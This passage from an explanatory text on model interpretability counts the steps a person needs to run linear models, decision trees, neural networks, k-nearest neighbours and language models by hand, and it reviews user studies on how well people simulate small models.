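The tree is so large because it repeats itself. A patient who answers yes and then no is in the same position as one who answers no and then yes, since both have one of each with 19 questions left. But the branches of a tree never rejoin, so it needs two identical copies of everything that follows. A binary decision diagram is like a tree except that different branches can lead to the same question. In the majority diagram, a patient's position depends only on how many times each answer has come up. Until the run ends, each count can be anything from 0 to 10, so the diagram needs 11 × 11 = 121 questions. A run still takes 11 to 21 comparisons, and every patient answers the same questions in the same order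 as in the tree.

A random forest, which takes a majority vote among many trees, can also avoid the repetition. Here, 21 trees with one question each are enough. Kumano and Akutsu (2022), in *Comparison of the Representational Power of Random Forests, Binary Decision Diagrams, and Neural Networks*, proved that some forests of n trees with n nodes in total can only be replaced by a single tree with at least on the order of 2<sup>n</sup>/√n nodes, the same rate of growth as in the majority example.

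These counts are for models that are right for every possible patient. A tree trained on a few thousand examples would have far fewer than 705,432 leaves and would sometimes be wrong, but the clinic might well prefer it.

### Odd and even numbers of answers

The majority example favours linear models, but no linear model can compute a slightly different rule, in which the clinic phones a patient if the number of yes answers is odd. This function, called parity, is useless for a clinic, but it is a standard test case in theoretical work because changing any one answer always changes the result.

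No linear model can compute parity from the answers, even for two questions. The total would have to be above zero for a patient who answers yes to only the first question and for one who answers yes to only the second. Adding these two totals gives both weights plus twice the intercept, so that sum would have to be above zero. But the total would have to be zero or below for a patient with no yes answers and for one with two. Those two totals add up to the same sum, so it would also have to be zero or below, which is a contradiction.

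A tree can predict from whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, but every path has to include every question, because changing any one answer changes the prediction. A tree for n questions therefore has 2<sup>n</sup> leaves, or 2,097,152 for 21 questions. If branches can rejoin, 41 question nodes are enough for the same 21 questions. The diagram has one node for the first question and two for each of the other twenty, one for people with an even number of yes answers so far and one for people with an odd number.

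Kumano and Akutsu describe a neural network for parity whose number of units grows only in proportion to the number of features. One can build a version with the same kind of hidden unit as in the clinic's network. The first unit outputs the number of yes answers, the second outputs that number minus 1, the third that number minus 2, and so on, with negative values replaced by zero. The final stage gives the first unit a weight of 1 and the others alternating weights of −2 and 2. For a patient with three yes answers, the units output 3, 2, 1 and then zeros, so the total is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. For a patient with four, the total is 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. An intercept of −0.5 then makes the result positive for odd numbers and negative for even ones.

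| How the model is written | Majority: stored size | Majority: steps | Parity: stored size | Parity: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 22 numbers | 43 | Impossible | – |
| Decision tree | 705,432 leaves | 11 to 21 | 2,097,152 leaves | 21 |
| Diagram with rejoining branches | 121 questions | 11 to 21 | 41 questions | 21 |
| Network with 21 hidden units | Not needed | – | 484 numbers | 946 |

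The network for parity is thousands of times smaller than the tree but takes 45 times as many steps. At ten seconds a step, someone would need more than two and a half hours to run the network, while the tree would take three and a half minutes if they could find their way around it. Counting the yes answers and checking whether the total is odd would be easier than using either model, but someone who has only the network's 484 numbers, or the tree's two million leaves, would have to discover this shortcut for themselves.

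A linear model also cannot do some jobs that involve exceptions. The clinic's original three-question tree phones patients who booked more than 30 days ahead, but lowers the threshold to 14 days for anyone who has missed an appointment, however many they have missed. In a linear model of the same two features, each missed appointment would have to lower the threshold by the same number of days. If the first lowered it from 30 to 14, the second would lower it to below zero, and the clinic would phone everyone who had missed two.

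Class matters partly because it determines how large a model has to be for a given job, and sometimes whether a model of that class can do the job at all. Neither linear models nor trees are always smaller, which is a reason to compare the actual models each class offers for the job.

### Rewriting a neural network as a tree

A model can also change class without changing any of its predictions. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) showed how to turn a neural network into an exactly equivalent tree. The method is easiest to follow for ReLU networks, whose hidden units replace negative totals with zero. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof for these networks. Once a person knows which hidden units are above zero, the rest of the network is a linear model. The tree therefore tests each unit in turn, and each leaf contains the linear model for that combination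 of results.

The tree for the clinic's network has three levels of questions. The question for unit A is whether 0.1 × days + 0.5 × missed appointments − 2 is above zero, and the questions for B and C have the same form. For today's patient, A and C are above zero and B isn't. This leads to a leaf with the formula 0.15 × days + 2 × missed appointments − 5.5, which gives 3 + 4 − 5.5 = 1.5, the same result as the network. The run takes 20 steps instead of the network's 22. But the tree stores 45 numbers, three for each of its seven questions and eight leaves, while the network stores 13. Two of the leaves could be removed because no possible patient reaches them.

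Aytekin found a similar trade-off in two small experiments, in which one network learned to approximate the square of a number and the other learned to separate two crescents of points. The first network's tree had 16 leaves, but many of its tests were redundant, such as testing whether a number is below 0.32 after establishing that it is below −1.16. Removing these tests left five leaves.

| Task | Model | Parameters | Comparisons | Multiplications and additions |
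|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of a number | Network | 13 | 4 | 16 |
| Square of a number | Tree | 14 | 2.6 on average | 2 on average |
| Two crescents | Network | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| Two crescents | Tree | 39 | 4.1 on average | 8.2 on average |

Aytekin presents the conversion as a way to address the black-box nature of neural networks, and it helps with very small ones. The tree for squares shows that the network uses five straight lines and treats positive and negative numbers differently, even though their squares are the same. But the number of leaves can double with every hidden unit. Aytekin notes that a first layer with 64 units gives at least 2<sup>64</sup> branches, about 18 billion billion, before any pruning. If the hidden units use a smooth curve instead of replacing negative totals with zero, the exact tree is infinitely wide.

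The conversion makes it hard to maintain that trees are interpretable simply because they are trees, since every neural network would then be interpretable too, once rewritten as one. Aytekin's tree does differ from an ordinary tree, because it tests weighted sums instead of one feature at a time. That difference explains why a path through it doesn't read like a sentence about a patient, but it has little to do with whether a person can carry out the steps.

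Converting a tree into a neural network takes much less storage than the reverse. Kumano and Akutsu proved that any tree with n nodes has an equivalent neural network whose number of units is at most proportional to n. The network has one unit for each branch, which checks a condition; one for each leaf, which checks that all the conditions on its path hold; and one for each possible prediction. The clinic's tree becomes a network with 12 units. Some networks are much smaller than the trees they replace. Jaakkola and Lee, in *Locally Constant Networks*, show that M hidden units are enough to represent certain trees with 2<sup>M</sup> leaves, so 20 units can replace about a million leaves.

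However, Kumano and Akutsu's conversion loses the tree's main advantage for a person working by hand. Someone running the tree follows only one path, while someone running the network has to calculate every unit, including those for leaves the patient cannot reach. For the tree with twenty levels, the conversion would replace twenty comparisons with millions of steps.

### Language models by hand

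Ten seconds a step is only a guess, but it gives an idea of how the models compare. The times below are for a person who takes no breaks and makes no mistakes.

| Model | Steps | Time at ten seconds a step |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's linear model | 5 | 50 seconds |
| Tree with 1,048,575 questions | 20 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| The clinic's neural network | 22 | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Linear model with 11 features | 23 | 3 minutes 50 seconds |
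| Linear model with 500 features | 1,001 | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Linear model with a million features | 2,000,001 | 231 days |
| GPT-2 small, one token | About 248 million | About 79 years |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, one token | About 208 billion | About 66,000 years |

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters and produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. As a rule of thumb, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives 248 million steps. This leaves out some of the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, so the true figure is higher. At ten seconds a step, a person working without breaks would need about 79 years to produce the first token and nearly 1,600 years to produce a sentence of 20 tokens. Even at one second a step, the first token would take almost eight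 years.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a much larger language model, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in November 2026. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it has about 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. The two numbers differ because the model is a "mixture of experts", which means that large parts of the network are divided into blocks, called experts, and only a few of them are used for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the same two counts for the model's predecessor, and Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that the predecessor uses only 16 of its 896 experts, about 1.8%, for each token. The active share of the parameters is higher, at just under 4%, because every token also goes through parts of the network that all tokens share.

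Like a tree, the model uses only part of what it stores for each input. It stores 2.8 trillion parameters, but the step count for a token depends only on the 104 billion along that token's route. If every parameter were active, working through one token by hand would take about 1.8 million years instead of 66,000. A person running the model would still need access to all the parameters, because the next token may take a different route. Just reading them aloud, at one a second, would take about 89,000 years.

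## What do nearest-neighbour methods show about counting parameters?

Language models are impossible to run by hand partly because they have so many parameters. The k-nearest neighbours method, which predicts the majority label among the k stored examples closest to the input, can have just as many, yet a person can learn how it works in a minute. In The Gradient's *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Owen Shen, then a computer science student at UC San Diego, notes that the method is "parameterized by your entire dataset", which could mean billions of points. Shen argues that it is still interpretable in a sense, because people can describe clearly what it does and see why it made a particular choice. An earlier version of the argument also included the claim that a person could quite feasibly perform the algorithm.

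K-nearest neighbours has parameters, although textbooks call it "non-parametric". Oh and Koh explain in *Non-parametric methods* that the term means the number of parameters increases with the number of training examples. A linear model with two features has three parameters whether it learned from a hundred patients or a million, while k-nearest neighbours stores another row for every patient. Training fixes these rows and every prediction uses them, so they are parameters in the ordinary sense.

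### Six past patients

Suppose the clinic has records of six past patients, including whether each one came to their appointment. It measures the wait in units of ten days, so today's patient, who booked 20 days ahead and has missed two appointments, has a 2 for both features. The clinic phones the patient if the method predicts that they won't come.

| Past patient | Wait (tens of days) | Missed appointments | Came? | Squared distance from today's patient |
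|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | No | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | No | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | Yes | 9 + 4 = 13 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | No | 1 + 9 = 10 |

With k = 1, the run goes as follows.

1. For each past patient, subtract today's patient's value from theirs on both features, square the two differences and add the squares. This takes five steps per patient, or 30 in all.
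2. Find the smallest of the six results, which takes five comparisons.
3. Copy that patient's label. Patient 2 is the nearest and came, so the clinic doesn't phone.

That is 35 steps, more than the clinic's neural network needs. The usual distance formula, one of several in Fund's *K Nearest Neighbor*, also takes the square root of each sum. A person can skip this step because the smallest sum also gives the smallest distance.

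With k = 3, someone can find the smallest result, cross it out, and do the same twice more. This takes 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 comparisons. The three nearest are patients 2, 3 and 4, and two of them stayed away, so this time the clinic phones. Counting the votes as two additions and a comparison brings the total to 45 steps.

The units also matter. If the clinic had recorded the wait in single days, the squared distance would be 400 to patient 4 but only 104 to patient 1. The three nearest would be patients 1, 2 and 3, two of whom came, so the clinic wouldn't phone. Fund warns that a feature with a wide range can dominate the distance, and that the method weights all features equally, including irrelevant ones. Anyone running the model by hand therefore needs to know how its builders scaled each feature, which is easy to leave out of a one-sentence description.

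### The cost of more examples

For N stored examples with d features, each distance takes d subtractions, d multiplications and d − 1 additions, or 3d − 1 steps. Finding the smallest distance takes N − 1 comparisons. The total for k = 1 is therefore N(3d − 1) + N − 1 = 3Nd − 1 steps.

Two well-known datasets show how quickly this grows. *Fast Nearest Neighbor Condensation for Large Data Sets Classification* (Angiulli, 2007) uses both. One has four measurements for each of 150 iris flowers, and the task is to tell three species apart. The other, MNIST, has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels.

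| Stored examples | Feature values stored | Steps for one prediction | Time at ten seconds a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 patients | 12 | 35 | 6 minutes |
| 150 irises | 600 | 1,799 | 5 hours |
| 60,000 digits | 47,040,000 | 141,119,999 | 45 years |

A larger k adds little work. Finding the three nearest digits instead of one takes about 120,000 more comparisons, less than a thousandth of the total.

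A linear model is far quicker for the same job. It can have 784 weights and an intercept for each of the ten digits, and predict the digit with the highest total. That takes 15,689 steps, or about 44 hours. Fund points out that k-nearest neighbours needs almost no training, because it only stores the data, but has to go through all of it for each prediction. This trade-off may be acceptable on a computer, but it is the worst one for someone working by hand, who does only the prediction.

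Some people may still prefer the method for its accuracy. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls proving with Peter Hart that the nearest-neighbour rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible rule. But the guarantee assumes infinitely many stored examples, which gives the builder a reason to keep storing more.

### A short rule and a long calculation

A person could not feasibly perform the nearest-neighbour algorithm on a huge dataset. With a billion stored patients and only two features, one prediction would take about 1,900 years. Stored size is an unusually good guide to the work in this class of model, because each stored feature value adds about three steps to each prediction. The number of questions in a decision tree is a much worse guide to the work of using the tree.

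But Shen is right that stored size alone can't measure simulatability, because it leaves out rule length. The instructions for k-nearest neighbours are as short for 60,000 digits as for six patients. If two models each store a thousand numbers, but one comes with a sentence of instructions and the other with forty pages of special cases, most people would much rather run the first.

A short rule doesn't distinguish k-nearest neighbours from a neural network, because the clinic's network also has one: take weighted sums, replace negative totals with zero, and repeat. Shen's better point is that only some short summaries of models help people simulate them. "It reports the labels of the points closest to the input" gives the purpose of the arithmetic, so someone can guess the output for a patient who closely resembles a stored one. Shen finds it harder to describe a neural network at the same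 level of detail, beyond calling it something like a high-dimensional surface that maps onto the data.

Teaching exercises often test this kind of understanding without most of the labour. One aim of Boston University's *k-Nearest Neighbors, Curse of Dimensionality, and Naive Bayes* is for students to predict the method's output by hand from a table of distances. For the six patients, the table covers 30 of the 35 steps. For the digits, it would cover 99.96% of them, but a student would still need a week of non-stop work to find the smallest of the 60,000 distances. A student can therefore get full marks on the exercise and still be unable to run a realistic model by hand.

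### Checking a reported neighbour

A person may also want to check an answer that a computer has already worked out. Suppose the clinic's software reports that today's patient will probably come, because patient 2, the nearest, came. Confirming the distance to patient 2 takes five steps, but any of the other five patients might be closer. To rule them out, a person has to calculate their distances and compare each one with patient 2's. The whole check takes 35 steps, as many as running the model from scratch.

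Someone checking a decision tree's answer also repeats the run, but the run is short because they follow one path and nothing on the other branches can affect the result. In the tree with a million questions, they can ignore all but twenty. With a nearest-neighbour model, they need to know something about how far away each stored patient is before they can ignore that patient.

Showing that an answer is wrong can take far fewer steps. If the software overlooked a closer example with a different label, anyone who knows which example it was can prove the mistake with two distances and one comparison. That takes 11 steps for the clinic and 4,703 for the digits, which reduces the time for the digits from 45 years to about 13 hours. The hard part is finding the overlooked example. A defence lawyer whose client received a nearest-neighbour risk score could quickly prove the score wrong with the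 right past case, but could not tell by hand whether such a case exists.

With few features, a list of each stored point's neighbours, prepared in advance, can shorten the check. *Finding Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification* (Eppstein, 2021) describes the Voronoi cell of a stored point, the region of inputs at least as close to it as to any other stored point. Each wall of the cell lies halfway between that point and a neighbour, so to confirm that an input is inside the cell, a person only has to compare the input's distance to the point with its distances to the neighbours. With two features, a point has fewer than six neighbours on average, however many patients the clinic has stored, so a typical check would take about 40 steps.

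The person checking would have to trust that the list is complete. The list also stops helping as the number of features grows because, as Eppstein notes, every cell can share a wall with every other, so the list for one digit could include all the rest.

### Keeping fewer examples

The most direct way to reduce the work is to store fewer examples. In 1968, Peter Hart proposed condensing, which looks for a smaller set of examples that still gives the right label for all the others. As Angiulli describes it, the procedure keeps the first example, then goes through the rest in order, predicting each one's label from the nearest example kept so far. It keeps any example whose label it predicts wrongly, and repeats the pass until there is nothing to add.

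For the six patients, the procedure starts by keeping patient 1, who came. It correctly predicts that patient 2 came, but wrongly predicts the same of patient 3, so it keeps patient 3. Patient 4 is closer to patient 3 than to patient 1, and the prediction is right. Patient 5 is also closer to patient 3, but came, so the procedure keeps patient 5. It gets patient 6 right, and a second pass adds nobody. The clinic now stores three patients instead of six, and a prediction takes 17 steps instead of 35.

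However, today's patient now gets a different answer. Patient 2 has been removed, so the nearest of the remaining three is patient 3, and the clinic phones. Hart's procedure guarantees the right label for every stored patient, but it can change the predictions for new ones. The result also depends on the order of the records. If patient 2 had come first, the procedure would have kept only patients 2 and 3, a prediction would have taken 11 steps, and today's patient would have got the original answer.

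*Weighted Distance Nearest Neighbor Condensing* (2023) reports that finding the smallest set that works is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large dataset. Hart's procedure and its many successors instead find a reasonably small set. The difficulty affects only the builder's computer, which does the condensing once, before anyone runs the model by hand.

In Angiulli's experiments on the irises, Hart's procedure kept an average of 16 of 135 training examples and was right on 95.33% of new flowers, the same as the full set. A prediction by hand would take 32 minutes instead of four and a half hours. Across 16 small datasets, condensing lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on average. The share of examples kept ranged from less than 5% for one set of handwritten digits to more than half for some medical records. On a diabetes dataset, the procedure kept 52%. Even the full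 set was right only 69% of the time there, presumably because many patients had neighbours with the opposite label, and the procedure had to keep those patients.

Angiulli's faster procedure kept about a tenth of the MNIST digits and classified about 94.5% of new ones correctly. An earlier study reached 95% with the full set, though it used k = 3. The loss in accuracy is small for such a large reduction, but a person would still need about four and a half years to make one prediction.

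If the predictions must stay the same, builders can remove only the examples that don't affect them. Eppstein calls a stored point relevant if removing it would change the prediction for some possible input, and proves that dropping all the irrelevant points changes no nearest-neighbour prediction. Eppstein informally estimates that, for N points with d features and reasonably smooth data, the number of relevant points grows in proportion to N<sup>(d−1)/d</sup>. With a constant factor of 1, this would reduce 60,000 points with two features to about 245, and the time for a prediction from six weeks to four hours. With 784 features, it would leave about 59,000 points.

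As a compromise, *Coresets for the Nearest-Neighbor Rule* (2020) defines a reduced set whose answer for any input is the label of some original example that is almost as close as the nearest. The builder chooses how close counts as "almost". Patient 3 is about 1.4 times as far from today's patient as patient 2 is, so a builder who accepted neighbours up to 1.5 times as far away as the nearest would have to accept the changed prediction too.

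Prototypes are examples chosen because they represent their class well. In *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, Bien and Tibshirani (2011) describe the aim as sparsity in the samples, rather than the usual approach of using fewer features. Their method draws a ball of fixed size around each candidate, then looks for a small number of balls that cover as many examples of the right class, and as few of the others, as possible. It may leave unusual examples uncovered, so unlike Hart's procedure, it doesn't guarantee that every training example is classified correctly.

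Bien and Tibshirani tried prototype selection on 7,291 images of digits from American postcodes, each with 256 pixels, and show the first 88 prototypes selected. These include sevens with and without a serif, and many more zeros than ones, because people write zeros in more ways. A person would need about eight days to make a prediction using only these 88 images, compared with 21 months using the full set. Eight days is still too long for nearly any purpose, but 88 small pictures fit on a page, so prototypes help a person more with contemplating the whole model at once than with working through a prediction.

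### Skipping part of the arithmetic

A person can also save work without removing any examples, by stopping some distance calculations early. Each feature adds a squared difference, which is never negative, so the running total never falls. Once it reaches the smallest total from earlier examples, the current example can't be closer, and the person can move on to the next.

If the person goes through the six patients in order, patient 1 takes the full five steps and patient 2 takes seven, because the person now also checks the running total after each feature. The smallest squared distance is then 1. Each of the other four patients differs from today's patient by at least ten days in the wait alone, which gives a square of 1 or more, so each takes only three steps. The total is 24 steps instead of 35, and the prediction is certain to be the same, apart from the choice between examples that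 tie.

This shortcut adds one line to the instructions and doesn't reduce accuracy, but the method is still too slow to do by hand on the digits. Even if one pixel were enough to rule out each image after the first, the person would still spend three steps on each, or about three weeks in total. If they needed a tenth of the pixels on average, the work would take about six years, including the comparison after each pixel.

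To do better, a person has to skip whole groups of examples. They could sort the six patients by wait, start at 20 days, and find patient 2 with a squared distance of 1. The next waits in either direction are 10 and 30 days. Both are far enough away to rule out everyone at or beyond them, so the search ends after 11 steps, plus a few comparisons to find the right place in the list. A search tree extends this idea to several features by dividing the examples into regions, so a person can rule out a whole region at once.

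Search trees work poorly with many features, because the nearest examples are no longer close on any one feature. Fund considers 100 examples spread evenly over the possible inputs. To find three of them, a person would expect to search 3% of the range with one feature, 17% of each feature's range with two, and 70% with ten. The problem may be less severe for real images, which aren't spread evenly, but Eppstein reports that with many features even approximate search structures are only slightly faster than checking every example. Approximate search can also return an example that isn't the nearest. And someone using any of these structures has to learn how to search it, so the rule loses some of the brevity that made the method attractive.

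### Whether the neighbours explain the prediction

People who call k-nearest neighbours interpretable usually expect someone to look at the neighbours, not calculate 60,000 distances. Christoph Molnar, who wrote a widely used book on interpretable machine learning, argues that the method is then only as interpretable as a single stored example. A past patient's record is easy to take in if it has two features, but not if it has hundreds or thousands. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues make the same objection in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) and add that it is unclear which of so many features matter.

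The number of features can't be the whole problem, because people recognise a picture of a 4 at a glance even though it has 784 pixels. Molnar seems to allow for this. *Methods Overview*, a chapter on Molnar's website, describes a similar method for images and says that showing the k similar images fully explains a prediction.

Seeing the nearest neighbours is not always enough to understand a prediction. A person and the method may find two images similar for different reasons. Fund notes that images at the same pixel distance from an original can look very different to a person. In an example from Barceló and colleagues, changing 13 pixels of a handwritten 4 makes its nearest neighbour a 9. Someone who saw only the original neighbour, another 4, could not tell which 13 pixels those were, and finding the smallest such change is computationally hard for some measures of distance. There may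 also be many neighbours to look at. A common rule of thumb, which Fund mentions, sets the number of neighbours, k, to the square root of the number of examples, which gives 245 images for MNIST.

Still, the prediction is based on the neighbours, whereas the similar cases that people sometimes show to explain a neural network's output may not be the basis for that output. The other stored examples matter only because they are further away. With k = 1, today's patient gets "don't phone" because patient 2, the nearest neighbour, came. If a receptionist had recorded patient 2's attendance wrongly, correcting the entry would reverse the prediction, and the clinic could find the mistake by looking up a single appointment.

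## How well do people and language models run the models they are shown?

A step count measures the work needed to run a model, but not how often people complete that work correctly. To measure that, Slack and colleagues gave 1,000 people the worksheets that supplied some of the earlier examples and marked their answers.

### A thousand people with worksheets

Slack and colleagues recruited people with at least a high-school education and paid them $3.50. Each participant received a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. For each model, they ran it on an input and answered yes or no, then answered a what-if question about a slightly different input. At the end, participants could say they hadn't really tried and still get paid. The analysis covers the 930 who said they had tried and who passed a check on simple addition. The right answer was yes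 for half of the inputs, so someone who guessed would be right half the time.

| Model | Ran it correctly | Answered the what-if question correctly | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Participants did best with the tree on both tasks, by a wide margin. They also ran the neural network better than they could have by guessing, which counts against the view that neural networks are opaque by nature. The difference between the network and the logistic regression was only 36 people, and Slack and colleagues could not rule out chance. The difference was clearer on what-if questions, where a change to one feature can affect every hidden unit. On those questions, participants' score with the network was no better than chance by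 their test.

Their test was strict, however. They multiplied every p-value (the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least as extreme) by 28, the number of comparisons they had considered. Without this correction, the 36-person difference would have fallen just inside the usual 5% limit, and so would people's small lead over guessing on what-if questions about the network. The study therefore does not rule out that people are slightly better at running logistic regression than networks, or that they have a little skill at what-if questions about networks.

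The raw percentages overstate how many people could run the models, because people who guessed would have been right half the time. If we assume, as a rough correction, that everyone who failed to run a model guessed, then only about 54% of participants ran the tree, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the network. These models were tiny. The logistic regression worksheet with five features, for example, involves about a dozen steps and one exponential. The participants had finished high school and said they tried, yet by this estimate nearly three-quarters of them could not run the logistic regression, a type of model that textbooks offer as the standard example of interpretability.

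Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants misunderstood the worksheets for the logistic regression and the neural network, which were laid out as rows of blank boxes, while the tree was an ordinary flow chart. They stress that their results apply to the models together with these particular layouts. A clearer worksheet might have made the sums easier, and participants would probably have done worse with a tree printed as computer code.

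### Operations as a measure of difficulty

Slack and colleagues also wanted a single number that would predict how hard a model of any class is to run. They proposed the number of operations counted in a traced program, which rises by three for each level of a tree (17 for five levels and 32 for ten).

Before collecting data, Slack and colleagues predicted that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the number of operations rose. People did take longer, most clearly when they ran the model. Some participants spent more than half an hour on a neural network, and Slack and colleagues doubt that anyone would persist that long without the fear of losing their pay. What-if questions took much less time than running the model, so participants were probably not repeating the whole calculation. When answering these questions about the network, participants could see their earlier entries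 but had no boxes for redoing the sums.

Accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for trees. The logistic regressions and the networks showed no clear trend, perhaps because each class covered a narrow range of sizes. Their ranges also didn't overlap, so no logistic regression could be compared with a network of equal size. The results are therefore consistent with networks being harder because of their class or because of their size.

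The same problem affects the most quotable finding, that people struggle with models of more than about 100 operations. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which were above this level, but no other model in the study was as large. A tree would need a path of about 33 levels to reach 100 operations, and Slack and colleagues worried about fitting such big models on a screen. They say further work is needed to tell whether the number of operations or the networks themselves caused the failures. The count also includes every time the program fetched a number, so 100 operations involve far fewer than 100 multiplications, additions and comparisons.

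People did best with the trees even though the artificial data suited logistic regression better. The data consisted of points on either side of a straight boundary, usually a slanted one. A logistic regression can represent such a boundary exactly with one weight per feature, while a tree has to approximate the slant in steps, using yes-or-no questions. The trees also had no depth limit and could grow large. This result fits the idea that the difficulty of running a tree depends on the length of the path a person follows, not on the branches they never visit.

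### Two features or eight

Keeping the class fixed helps show the effect of size alone. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used only linear models in four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The models predicted apartment prices in a single New York neighbourhood. One used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The other used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only the apartment's features and the predicted price.

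Among typical apartments, the researchers used only those that the two models priced the same to the nearest $100,000, so participants' answers could differ only because of what they saw of the model. In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves. A fifth group had no model.

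People who could see the two-feature model predicted its output best. Those who could see the eight-feature model made larger errors than people who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, but they found the same pattern in a second experiment with 750 new people and prices divided by ten.

The result is odd because anyone shown the eight-feature model's weights could have matched its predictions every time with a calculator. This takes sixteen multiplications and additions, compared with four for the two-feature model. Most people who saw eight weights evidently didn't do the calculation, and they had little reason to, since they earned a flat $2.50 whatever they answered. The weights seem to have distracted them from making a sensible guess.

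The experiment therefore measures how well people predict the output more than it measures simulatability. It still matters for simulatability because these people were unwilling to work through sixteen steps, which a person can easily do in reasonable time. A nurse with many patients to see might behave the same way.

A pilot for a later experiment suggests that some people had memorized the two-feature model. Participants gave their own price for each new apartment before seeing the model's prediction, and those who could see the two-feature model gave prices closer to its prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the two weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and were using them. Two round numbers are easy to remember, so this is close to Lipton's requirement that a person hold the whole model in mind.

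### Noticing when the model is wrong

People usually want to see inside a model so that they can catch its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether this works with the last apartment in their first two experiments, which they invented to expose a weakness in the models. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms. At $350,000 per bathroom, the two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the predicted price, although few buyers would pay that much for them in a one-bedroom apartment.

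People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't, and their own estimates stayed closer to the model's inflated price, whether the model had two features or eight. The researchers suggest two reasons. First, a screen full of numbers may keep people from noticing that the apartment is strange. Second, people who can predict the model well have just written down a price that is far too high, which may influence their own estimate. Those who couldn't see the weights tended to assume, wrongly, that the model would take the odd layout into account, so they expected it to predict a lower price. This may have helped them give a more realistic price themselves.

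In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices themselves before the model appeared. This time, those who saw the weights corrected the error about as well as those who didn't. Looking at each apartment first may have been enough to make the extra bathrooms stand out.

A fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, tested the explanation directly. Some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the error, as before. With it, people corrected the error more, and the difference between those who saw the weights and those who didn't was no longer statistically significant. The difference almost disappeared for one of the two strange apartments, but the test was less decisive for the other, which had three bathrooms in 350 square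 feet.

Visible weights can still help people find mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they designed the strange apartments by looking at the weights and seeing that the model would overvalue bathrooms. But they had time and were searching for a weakness, while their participants were pricing one apartment after another. Being able to reproduce the model's answer didn't help the participants tell that it was bad.

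The study's evidence about size is also limited because it compared only two models, which can't represent all small and large ones. Participants saw all eight features of the apartment even when the model used only two, so some may have thought the smaller model too crude to trust. The larger model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which makes statistical sense when bedrooms have a separate weight but may have looked like a mistake.

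### A shorter tree for the same decisions

In *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026) varied the size of a decision tree without changing its decisions. They asked 186 people, nearly all without military experience, to play a soldier at a checkpoint and decide whether approaching vehicles were hostile. The decision depended on three yes-or-no features: whether the vehicle had more than one occupant, whether it slowed down, and whether there was any other sign of a threat.

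One group learned a short tree with three questions. A vehicle with several occupants counts as not hostile, with no further questions. A lone driver who doesn't slow down counts as hostile, and one who does counts as hostile only if there is another sign of a threat. The second group learned a complete tree, which uses all three questions for every vehicle and has eight leaves. The third learned a table that lists a risk for each of the eight combinations of answers, where any risk above 50% means hostile. All three models give the same answer for every vehicle.

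Participants studied their model for three minutes, then classified vehicles in video clips under time pressure until they got every combination right five times in a row. About 15 minutes later, they had to reproduce the model from memory in a surprise test.

| Model | Cases it lists | Average error rate | Average score on the memory test | Perfect scores on the memory test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
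| Short tree | 4 | 10.1% | 98.0% | 93.5% |
| Complete tree | 8 | 12.6% | 91.0% | 79.0% |
| Table | 8 | 13.1% | 82.3% | 48.4% |

People made fewer errors with the short tree than with the complete tree, even though both belong to the same class and make the same decisions. Error rates were nearly the same for the complete tree and the table, which list the same number of cases in different forms. This is about the most direct evidence that size matters more than form when people apply a model. The differences in errors were between small and medium by Keller and colleagues' own tests, although their abstract describes all the effects as large.

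The form may matter more for memory. Far more people reproduced the complete tree perfectly than the table, perhaps because a tree has a visible structure, while the table is a list of percentages that people have to learn one by one. The experiment can't separate the effect of stored size from that of step count, because the short tree has less of both. If all eight combinations are equally common, the short tree takes 1.75 comparisons on average, while the complete tree always takes three.

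### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

A model can be large in several ways, some harder for people to handle than others. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied this with decision sets in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. A decision set is an unordered collection of if–then rules, so a person can scan it for the rule that applies.

The rules described aliens' food preferences in one version and which medicines would suit them in the other. Lage and colleagues chose aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and each question concerned a new alien. Participants did three tasks: using the rules to make a recommendation, checking someone else's recommendation, and judging whether changing one fact would make a difference.

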